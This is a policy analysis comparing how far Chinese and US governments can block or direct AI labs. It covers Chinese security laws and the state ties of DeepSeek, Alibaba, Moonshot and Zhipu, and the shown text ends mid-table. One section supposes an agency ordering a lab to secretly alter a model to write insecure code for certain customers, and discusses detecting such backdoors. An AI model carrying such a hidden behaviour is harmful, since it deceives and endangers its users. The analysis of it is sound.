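# Whether AI labs in one country are independent of each other and of their government: China and the United States

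## What makes a lab independent of its government

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the industry, a "lab" is a company that develops its own advanced general-purpose models. Each lab has its own managers and customers and competes with other labs at home and abroad.

All the labs in one country are also subject to the same government, which can license their products, buy from them, cut off their supplies or punish their managers, and may in some circumstances be able to command them. A count of labs can therefore overstate the number of separate decision-makers. If Beijing could make four Chinese labs withhold a model on the same day, or Washington could make five American labs build the same system for the army, each group would be a single decision-maker for that purpose. Separately owned labs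 that one government can make act together form a bloc. Whether such blocs exist matters to a foreign customer who wants a second supplier in case the first cuts it off, and to a diplomat who needs to know whether a government can keep a promise about what its labs will do.

Four Chinese labs come up most often in this debate. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, a technology giant, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Their main American rivals are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and describes the American frontier as largely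 a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The American labs are ahead in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis, which scores models across many benchmarks, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, and Tom's Hardware suggests it may now grow to nine.

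### Blocking and directing

Blocking power is a government's ability to stop or delay something a lab wants to do, such as releasing a model. Directing power is its ability to make a lab do something it would not otherwise do, such as building a system or removing a restriction. A city uses blocking power when it refuses a café owner a permit for pavement tables, and directing power when it orders the owner to install a wheelchair ramp.

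In practice, the power to block and the power to direct overlap. An official who will approve a release only if the lab first adds a filter is using a power to block in order to direct. The lab can still avoid adding the filter by giving up the release, an option it would not have if the official had full power to direct it.

Competition lawyers use a similar distinction. In a notice on merger review, the European Commission (2008) separates a shareholder who can determine a company's strategic decisions from one who can only veto them. It counts both as having control, because a shareholder who can cause a deadlock has decisive influence. In a joint venture, however, a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers normally gives a shareholder joint control, but a veto over winding the company up does not. By the same reasoning, a government that can veto a lab's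 choice of chief executive has more control over the lab than one that can only block the release of a single model.

A state also has powers that a shareholder lacks. The European Commission does not treat these powers as control when the state acts as a public authority to protect the public interest, provided that the powers have neither the aim nor the effect of giving it decisive influence over the company. An ordinary safety rule would not count as control. But governments influence AI labs mostly through public authority and much less through shares, so for labs the test depends mostly on the proviso. People disagree about when a licensing system stops protecting the public and starts letting the state run the company.

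### Powers on paper and powers in use

A statutory power can go unused for decades. The European Commission treats the existence of veto rights in a joint venture as enough to show control, even if no one uses them. For AI labs, an unused power is weaker evidence of government control. It may still shape conduct, because managers who expect an order may comply before it comes. But courts, politics or the lab's value to the state may equally make the power very hard to use.

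Threats are an intermediate case. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote about Chinese firms that practise covert, large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Where this amounted to theft, he wrote, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department answered questions on the subject by pointing to similar earlier statements.

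The orders a government has given are better evidence of how independent a lab is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have strong reason to keep serving foreign users, but that a US directive of June 2026 showed that regulators can override that preference.

If a lab would have done what its government wants anyway, its compliance doesn't show whether the government could have forced it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation, The Straits Times reports. But Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to distil, since it cuts costs and reduces their need for scarce chips.

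How many labs a government order covers is a separate question from how strongly it binds them. If an order covers only one lab, that lab's competitors can still sell what it cannot. An order covering every lab prevents this, but it does not by itself make the labs a bloc, just as all the restaurants in a town may obey the same smoking ban and have nothing else in common.

### The channels of leverage

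Governments have six main ways to influence labs. A government that owns part of a lab can vote on its decisions. Its power sometimes exceeds its stake, as with a golden share, a small state holding with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. A government can also require a licence for a release, an export or the sale of the company. It can reward a lab with contracts and punish it by cancelling them. It can control the supply of chips, and so how much computing power a lab has for training. It can restrict staff through travel bans, security clearances and rules on what foreign employees may see. Finally, it can use emergency powers such as those in the US Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president put government orders first and steer industrial supply for national defence.

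A government can combine these channels. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might run the development of very powerful AI, suggests that the US executive could use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept its contracts. If the government used such contracts to take up the computing that frontier training needs, private labs would effectively be banned from that training, even though the orders went to their computing suppliers. The result would be close to nationalisation, but without a change of ownership. No US government has done this to AI labs, and the paper offers it as a possibility.

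### How trade and competition officials test independence

Officials in Washington and Brussels already decide, in matters unrelated to AI, whether companies that look separate are really one. In antidumping cases, where American producers complain of unfairly cheap imports, the US Department of Commerce presumes that a government controls every company in a "nonmarket economy" and gives them all a single duty rate. An exporter can earn its own rate by showing that the government does not control its export activities, either in law or in fact.

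*Rates for entities exporting merchandise from nonmarket economies in antidumping proceedings* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) sets out the current criteria. A majority government stake rules out a separate rate. So does a smaller stake if the government can also veto the company's production, commercial and export decisions, or if government officials hold board seats or management posts with influence over those decisions. A company not ruled out on these grounds must still show that no law gives the government control of its exports. US officials then look at whether it sets its own export prices, signs its own contracts, picks its own managers and keeps its own proceeds.

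The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) concerned a plan by the French utility EDF and the Chinese nuclear company CGN to develop power stations together in Britain. China's central commission for state assets, SASAC, held 90 per cent of CGN, and Guangdong province held the rest. CGN's own European turnover was too small to bring the deal under EU review, so the deal needed review only if CGN did not count as a separate company. The Commission asked whether CGN decided its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could coordinate its conduct with that of other state firms, for instance through shared directors.

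The two companies answered that CGN was independent. They cited a 2008 Chinese law that separates government bodies from enterprises, articles of association under which SASAC could remove its own appointees only for misconduct, and an internal policy against sharing confidential information with other state companies. The Commission found the law's wording very broad. It ruled that CGN was not independent of SASAC, as Price reported for Reuters, and the deal came under review. According to the legal scholar Takeda (2018), this was the first time the Commission had treated CGN and other Chinese state energy firms as a single economic entity.

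Neither test carries over to AI labs as it stands. CGN belonged entirely to the state, which makes it a much easier case than a lab that began inside a hedge fund. The American presumption applies only to countries that Washington classes as nonmarket economies, so no American lab would ever face it, and using it to compare the two countries would assume half of the answer. The criteria are more useful than the presumption because who picks the managers and who can veto a decision are fair questions about a lab in either San Francisco or Hangzhou. But they don't cover emergencies, when a government that owns no part of a lab and appoints none of its managers may still be able to give it an order.

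### Five questions for every case

Because the channels differ so much, a fair comparison between Beijing and Washington has to put the same questions to each use of power.

1. *What is the instrument, and does it bind?* It may be a statute, a published rule, a letter to one company, a contract or a voluntary accord. It may also be informal guidance, an instruction that officials give by meeting or message without a published rule. Guidance with no legal force can still bind in practice if the official who gives it also decides on the lab's licences.
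2. *Does it forbid or command?* A ban is evidence of blocking power only. Conditions on a permission need a closer look, because they can amount to a command.
3. *Does it reach one lab or all?* A rule may also cover every lab on paper and hurt only some of them.
4. *What does refusal cost?* The price may be a fine, a lost contract, a loss of chips or prison. A lab that has refused and stayed in business is good evidence of independence, at least on that point.
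5. *Who can overturn it, and how fast?* A court, a legislature or a more senior official may be able to, or only the office that gave the order. Speed counts for a lot in this industry. Moonshot normally puts out a major model every six months, so an order that a court strikes down after a year has already covered two generations of its products.

A recent American rule shows how a government can affect another country's labs. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue these services, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

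The rule is published and binding. It prohibits, but it does not require any Chinese lab to build or change anything. On paper it reaches every Chinese lab that rents such computing, but it affects some more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems.

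The labs cannot really refuse, because it is the data centres that must get a licence. The labs just lose computing. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Zhipu's next flagship is also late, but one source attributes part of that delay to American companies' defences against distillation, which are a private measure. The Commerce Department itself reviews requests for relief case by case.

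So Washington can use the rule to slow several Chinese labs at once, but not to make any of them do anything. The rule may also push Moonshot toward Chinese suppliers. The Business Times reports that the company plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If it switches, it will depend more on suppliers that Beijing can reach.

### One actor or many rivals

On one view, a country's labs are in effect one actor, because a government that sees AI as decisive for national power will take charge of it once the stakes are high enough, whoever owns the companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the strong claim that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of every technology that has both civilian and military uses and materially changes state power.

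The other view is that the labs are rivals whose own managers decide what to build, while the state can only narrow their choices. Gul offers the best support for this view, describing Chinese companies that compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals.

The evidence for each view is too narrow to establish it. The historical claim concerns national security applications, but a state could control how its army uses a model while the labs compete freely over everything else. Companies can also compete for customers and still carry out the same government order. Bans, however broad, do not settle the question because both views predict them. If several labs carried out a command they disliked, that would be strong evidence for the first view, whether or not those labs had become a single state-led project. Evidence for the second view would include a lab refusing a command without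 losing its business.

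## China's intelligence and security laws: what they can require of an AI lab

Foreign governments that distrust Chinese technology often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017), which obliges every organisation and citizen to help with the state's intelligence work. If the article goes as far as those governments claim, Beijing already has the power to direct every lab in the country. Four other laws also affect what officials may ask of a lab, and some would be more useful to an official who wants something specific.

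| Law and article | Who may ask | For what | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017), Arts. 7 and 14 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | For obstruction, a warning or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution if it amounts to a crime |
| Data Security Law (2021), Art. 35 | Police and state security | Data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | 50,000–500,000 yuan for the company, 10,000–100,000 for the managers responsible |
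| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025), Art. 30 | Police and state security | Technical support for the same two purposes | An order to comply, then the same fines if the company still refuses or the case is serious |
| Counter-Espionage Law (2023 revision), Art. 41 | State security | "Necessary" help from telecoms and internet companies in an espionage investigation | For withholding data, the Data Security Law fines; for deliberate obstruction, up to ten days' detention |
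| Company Law (2023 revision), Art. 18 | No agency; the article concerns the party organisation inside the company | Conditions for party activities | None specified |

### What the articles require

The intelligence law is the broadest of these laws. Article 7 creates a general duty to cooperate with intelligence work and keep it secret, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies invoke that duty. An early draft listed the bodies that owed this duty, including enterprises. The final version refers only to "organizations", which *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a memorandum by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, treats as a catch-all term.

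The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that the law does not name China's intelligence services. A summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* identifies them as the state security departments and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. Article 2 of the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), gives them broad purposes, from protecting the regime to supporting sustainable economic development.

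Two provisions limit what the agencies can require. Companies must help only "according to the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations. Neither gives a manager much basis for refusing a request. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and found no explicit right to refuse. The law also sets no explicit penalty for refusing. To punish a refusal, an agency would have to treat it as obstruction of intelligence work under Article 28. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers may file a complaint under Article 27, but the article does not give it a hearing before a judge.

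The Data Security Law is more precise. Article 35 requires police and state security to complete "strict approval procedures" before they collect data, but it does not require a court's approval. The company must then cooperate. Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission. A Chinese lab that obeyed an American subpoena without permission could, in a serious case, be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. The maximum fine for refusing to cooperate with a Chinese agency is 500,000 yuan.

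The Cybersecurity Law's duty of technical support, Article 28 in older commentary, became Article 30 when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Other articles also moved by two places. For example, the old Article 40, on the secrecy of user information, is now Article 42, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the new number for the duty of support but omits the penalty for refusing it. Two Japanese translations give the penalty as Article 70: JETRO's *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency, and City-Yuwa's *ネットワーク安全法* (2026), from a Tokyo law firm.

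The duty of technical support falls on "network operators", a term that covers the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services over them. A lab with a public chatbot fits that definition. The fines for refusing to help state security are small for a large company, since 500,000 yuan is only about $74,000. Article 69 sets much heavier penalties for failing to remove banned content, which in the worst cases can include a fine of 10 million yuan and the loss of the company's operating licence. The threat of detention under the intelligence law may matter more to a lab's managers than either fine.

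The Counter-Espionage Law applies only when state security is investigating espionage. Article 41 lists internet service providers among the companies that must help (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). But the 2023 revision greatly widened the definition of espionage. The US counterintelligence agency, NCSC (2023), warned that the definition had expanded from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security. Under a definition that wide, investigators could usually find a reason to contact a lab.

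Article 18 of the Company Law (Article 19 before the 2023 revision) provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies and obliges companies to give them the conditions they need for their activities. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more full members work. In state-owned companies the party organisation has a formal role in major decisions, but in private companies the Company Law gives it no board seat or veto over products. If the branch secretary is also a senior manager, the party can still pass an instruction to the company through that person without using the security laws.

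### The dispute over Huawei

Lawyers have argued most about these laws in the case of Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. The Financial Times reported that Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission. The opinion, from May 2018, held that Chinese law gave the authorities no power to make Huawei put backdoors, or hidden means of access, into its equipment.

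Clifford Chance, a London law firm, reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion and generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* pointed out that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Sinopsis also doubted Zhong Lun's independence because the firm's founding partner was a deputy party secretary. The partner's party position is a reason for caution about the opinion, but it does not show that the firm misread the statutes.

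Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in March 2019 in a note reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*. He did not find the opinion convincing, mainly because Zhong Lun wrote as if statutes effectively limited what the Chinese government could demand of a company. According to Clarke, however, another legal scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

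According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged in 2019 that organisations and citizens had to assist intelligence work, as critics had said, but added that China asked its companies to obey local law abroad.

Mannheimer Swartling examined which companies the intelligence law covers, but not what it requires of them. The firm relied on an English translation and on principles of international law, and did not predict how a Chinese court would rule. It concluded that the law covers every company established in China, including foreign-owned ones, and could extend to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Even if the law did not cover a subsidiary, the Chinese parent could replace its managers, and any Chinese citizens on its staff would be personally bound by the law. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, likewise notes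 that several of China's security laws apply beyond its borders. The Cybersecurity Law, however, covers only networks in mainland China, so it would not apply to foreign users' conversations that a Chinese lab stored with a subsidiary in Singapore, although the intelligence law might.

Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argues that the wording of the intelligence law matters less than people claim. The other statutes support his view, since the police and state security could still collect a lab's data under the Data Security Law even if China repealed Article 7.

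Huawei was also better able to resist than a chatbot company would be. It sells equipment that other companies operate, so it could argue that duties on network operators fell on its customers, whereas a lab that runs its own chatbot holds users' conversations itself.

### Conversations, weights and a hidden change

Suppose a state security agency asks a Beijing lab that runs a popular chatbot for a foreign journalist's conversations. A month later, it asks for the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers the model learned in training. Finally, it asks the lab to secretly alter the model so that it writes insecure code for certain customers.

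The conversations are the easiest to get. Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers the request, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law covers any technical help in finding and reading the files. If the agency suspects espionage, it can also invoke Article 41 of the Counter-Espionage Law. The lab would have little ground for refusing. It could point to Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law, which forbids network operators to pass on personal information without consent and has no express exception for security agencies. But the Personal Information Protection Law lets companies process personal information without consent when necessary to meet a legal duty.

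The journalist could avoid the problem by running the model elsewhere. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them on their own servers. The lab then never receives the conversations.

The agency can also get published weights without any legal request. To get the unreleased model, it could again use Article 35, because the Data Security Law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which plainly includes a file of weights. But the agency may collect data to protect national security or investigate crime, so if it only wants a good model for its own analysts, it must rely on a broad reading of national security. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law requires officials who supervise cybersecurity to keep trade secrets confidential. None of the articles in the table settles whether an agency may use a model it has obtained.

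The hidden change differs from the other demands because it would require the lab to make something new instead of handing over what it has. None of the articles in the table mentions altering a product, so the agency would have to argue that sabotage counts as "technical support" under the Cybersecurity Law or as "necessary" assistance under Article 14 of the intelligence law. But Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers to install malicious programs and requires them to tell users promptly about security defects, with no exception for defects that an agency requested. The agency might answer that a model that tends to write bad code is not a "malicious program", a term the law does not define.

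Zhong Lun's approach would help the lab most with this request. Article 30 covers only activities "carried out in accordance with law", and an agency that asks for something Article 24 prohibits is arguably acting outside the law. But the lab would still need someone with the power to tell the agency that it is acting unlawfully.

Officials can also openly demand changes to a model. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, provincial or higher authorities that find a significant security risk in a network can summon the operator's head, and the company must then fix the problem as they require. This gives officials power to direct the company, but the power's stated purpose is to remove security risks, so it would be an odd basis for ordering a company to introduce one.

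### When courts cannot restrain the party

The main objection to reading the statutes this closely is that they may not restrain anyone. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says in *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) that the Communist Party uses the law only when the result suits it, and that the law neither limits the party's power nor holds its central leaders to account. If the commission is right, a lab could not count on Article 24 to protect it from a demand for a hidden change. The small fines would also understate the risk of refusing, since officials could put pressure on the lab in ways that have nothing to do with these laws.

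Officials may seldom use this power. A US congressional investigation in 2012 concluded that Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE would probably have to cooperate with a malicious request from Beijing, but it did not conclude that any breach of national security had occurred. Beijing also has a reason for restraint, because foreign customers might drop all Chinese models if researchers found a backdoor in one. That reason is weaker for user conversations, which an agency could copy without anyone outside the lab noticing.

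The commission has the better argument about whether a lab could refuse. The articles give a lab no independent body to appeal to before complying, and managers who live in China have to consider risks beyond the fine.

The laws are weaker evidence that China's labs form a bloc than critics of the laws suggest. An agency could ask every lab for the same data and technical help on the same day, but the articles on assistance do not explicitly authorize it to choose a lab's research projects or merge several labs' work. The government would have to find that authority elsewhere or act without it.

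None of these statutes, legal opinions or government warnings documents a request to an AI lab for conversations, weights or a hidden change to a model. American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, but it may have given any such help willingly. A lab's silence is weak evidence that it has received no request, because Article 7 would oblige it to keep an intelligence request secret. A leaked order or a former employee's testimony would be stronger evidence. Outside researchers can also test published weights for suspicious behaviour, but if they found a backdoor, they could not tell from the weights who had asked for it.

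## How close DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are to the Chinese state

China's security laws apply to all four labs. The state's other means of influence, such as shareholdings, contracts and the memory of past punishments, vary more from lab to lab. DeepSeek's founder controls his company almost alone. Stock-market investors own most of Alibaba, but its managers will remember the long regulatory campaign against it. Moonshot grew with money from venture capital firms and Alibaba, and Zhipu has taken money from several city governments.

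### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it from 2023. In April 2025, US congressional investigators put High-Flyer's initial funding of DeepSeek at $420 million and noted that the two companies shared a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026. Liang held nearly 90 per cent of the company before that round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and put in about $3 billion himself. Most other investors had to join a limited partnership that he manages and keep their stakes for five years. The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had at one point planned to lead the round, but in the end it invested about $150 million. It was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, according to The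 Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But at a valuation above $50 billion, its stake was less than 0.3 per cent.

State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) that DeepSeek raised in its second round in October 2026, up from 2 per cent in June. These figures come from 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

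None of this second-round money carries voting rights. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, company records from November show that the investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. The state's part of that stake is a little under 5 per cent of the company. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the arrangement. Those who joined had almost no room to negotiate and saw limited information.

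A government that controlled DeepSeek through its shares would be unlikely to have accepted such terms. US antidumping officials look for a state veto or an official in an influential post as signs of state control, and neither has come to light at DeepSeek. However, 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of the state-linked investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. The state could block that listing, because it needs the securities regulator's consent.

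On chips, DeepSeek has done what Beijing wants. Over the year to June 2026, it helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve how their products run large models, according to Mint. V4, the model it released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips. This is weak evidence that it is obeying the government, because a lab that cannot freely buy American chips has its own reasons to make Chinese ones work. DeepSeek also hasn't given up on Nvidia. The rising price of Nvidia's best chips was one reason it doubled its fundraising target in the autumn, according to 杨.

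American officials claim that DeepSeek's ties to the state go much further. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused the company of secretly passing American users' data to the Communist Party and of altering its answers to match party propaganda (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Its main evidence on data was that security researchers had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile. The committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through this link. China Mobile has since invested in DeepSeek and held a little over 1 per cent of the company, according to the November records.

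Two months later, a senior State Department official alleged anonymously that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. As evidence, the official said that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

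The reporters could not verify the procurement records, and DeepSeek did not answer their questions about privacy or chips. A spokesman for China's Defence Ministry called the report a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*) but did not address the records.

Because DeepSeek's weights are public, a tender that names the company may show only that an army institute wants a contractor to install the model. Two other claims have the same problem. *The Select* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) describes military institutes using DeepSeek's tools to write code, and *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports on a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, about models that the military later used. The State Department official said that DeepSeek's help went beyond open access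 to its models. The alleged services to PLA institutes would be help of that kind, and a contract or an invoice could prove them, but the US government has published neither.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, has the right to nominate a majority of the board, so buying shares would not by itself give the state control. Alibaba's customers include government bodies, and its home city, Hangzhou, has used its City Brain system to manage traffic since 2016. The company has a long-standing Communist Party committee, and its founder, Jack Ma, is a party member.

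Ma's membership did not protect him after he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai in October 2020. Within days the regulators had summoned him, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic revenue, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Alibaba accepted the penalty, and that September it promised to spend 100 billion yuan by 2025 on "common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's programme for reducing inequality. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control of the company.

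These events are evidence of different state powers. Halting the share sale was the clearest use of the power to block. The fine punished conduct that competition authorities elsewhere also punish. The 100 billion yuan pledge comes closest to the state directing a company, since Alibaba undertook to do something it had not previously planned. No published order required the pledge, but a company that has just paid a record fine may not need one. Xi included Ma in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, which many people in China took as a sign that the campaign was over.

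The state also holds a golden share in part of Alibaba. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. The special rights attached to such shares usually include a say over content. The stake does not extend to the team that builds the Qwen models, although an official on the subsidiary's board would presumably have access to executives elsewhere in the group.

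On 15 November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for "operations" against American targets and gave the Chinese authorities customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) notes that the newspaper could not verify the claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reports that the memo did not specify the targets. Alibaba called the allegations "complete nonsense", and a Chinese embassy spokesman called them a distortion of the facts, according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025).

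In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar argued that Alibaba had "no choice" but to hand over data, because it would otherwise suffer as Ma had. Ma's treatment does show that defiance has serious consequences. But regulators punished Ma for a public speech and Alibaba for its terms for merchants, and neither case involved a request for data. Even if Alibaba would have to comply with such a request, that doesn't show that it received one.

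On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, and Alibaba sued. The Pentagon's grounds are that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the state-assets commission, and contributes to the defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba says it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. Its petition, quoted in AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), argues that "a regulator is not an affiliate", and Alibaba says every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules.

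Alibaba also objects to the procedure. The Pentagon posted a version of the list in February and withdrew it within minutes. Alibaba then submitted evidence and answered questions, but says it got no reply, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*.

The Pentagon supported its decision to classify Alibaba as a Chinese military affiliate in court mainly with news reports. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) finds that these reports show how closely the company follows the government's strategy, especially on censorship. Alibaba filters its own services, as the law demands, but it goes beyond compliance by also selling automated filtering of text, images and video to other companies. The filtering is still a commercial product, and it is weak evidence of ties to the army.

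On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with firms that lobby for Alibaba. The order left Alibaba on the Pentagon's China blacklist while the main case continues, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. In earlier cases, Xiaomi sued and got its designation removed, while the drone maker DJI lost and has appealed.

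### Moonshot

Moonshot has the fewest visible ties to the state. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in 2023 with money from private investors. They included HongShan, which used to be the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital and has long raised money from foreign investors. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share.

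Beijing might be able to influence Moonshot indirectly by pressuring Alibaba, which owns a minority stake in the company. Nobody has documented a case of this, and Alibaba would be poorly placed to pass on that pressure because it is only a minority shareholder and sells a competing model.

Moonshot has also departed from official preferences. It has relied on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips while Beijing promotes domestic chips, and its models, like Zhipu's, are more willing than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's to discuss China's human rights record, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter whose author has tested several Chinese models.

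Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American officials accused the company of distilling US models to build it. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Governments often defend their exporters, so the statement does not show that officials direct the lab.

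### Zhipu

Zhipu depends more on public money than the other three. In March 2025 alone, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in Zhipu of about 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan respectively. The total is nearly six times the company's 2024 revenue, which its Hong Kong prospectus of December 2025 puts at 312 million yuan. Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024.

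Zhipu's founders and their associates still kept the largest block of votes, about a third, according to the prospectus. The other shareholders included state funds, venture capital firms and technology companies such as Meituan and Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Zhipu listed its shares in January 2026, which gave it a source of money other than city governments.

About 85 per cent of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. This suits government offices and state-owned companies, which often don't want their files to leave the building. These customers could seriously hurt Zhipu by cancelling, which may give officials more influence over the company than the state's shares do.

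In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, saying they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's notice stated its conclusion in one sentence and named no contract or weapon. A year later Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. Beijing would have wanted this, but the US had also pushed Zhipu towards it, because the listing cut off the company's legal supply of Nvidia chips.

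The cities that fund Zhipu are competitors. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) points out that provincial and municipal governments bid against one another for talent and high-tech companies. A Hangzhou fund wants jobs in Hangzhou and has no obvious interest in making Zhipu cooperate with a lab in Beijing. State money from several cities may therefore give the central government less control than the same amount from one ministry.

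### The four compared

| Lab | Control | State money and presence | State customers | With or against official wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng (November 2026) | About $150 million from the national AI fund, with votes (June 2026); about 27% of the second round, without votes (October 2026) | Government services; PLA institutes, according to a US official (June 2025) | With: adapted V4 to Huawei chips (April 2026) |
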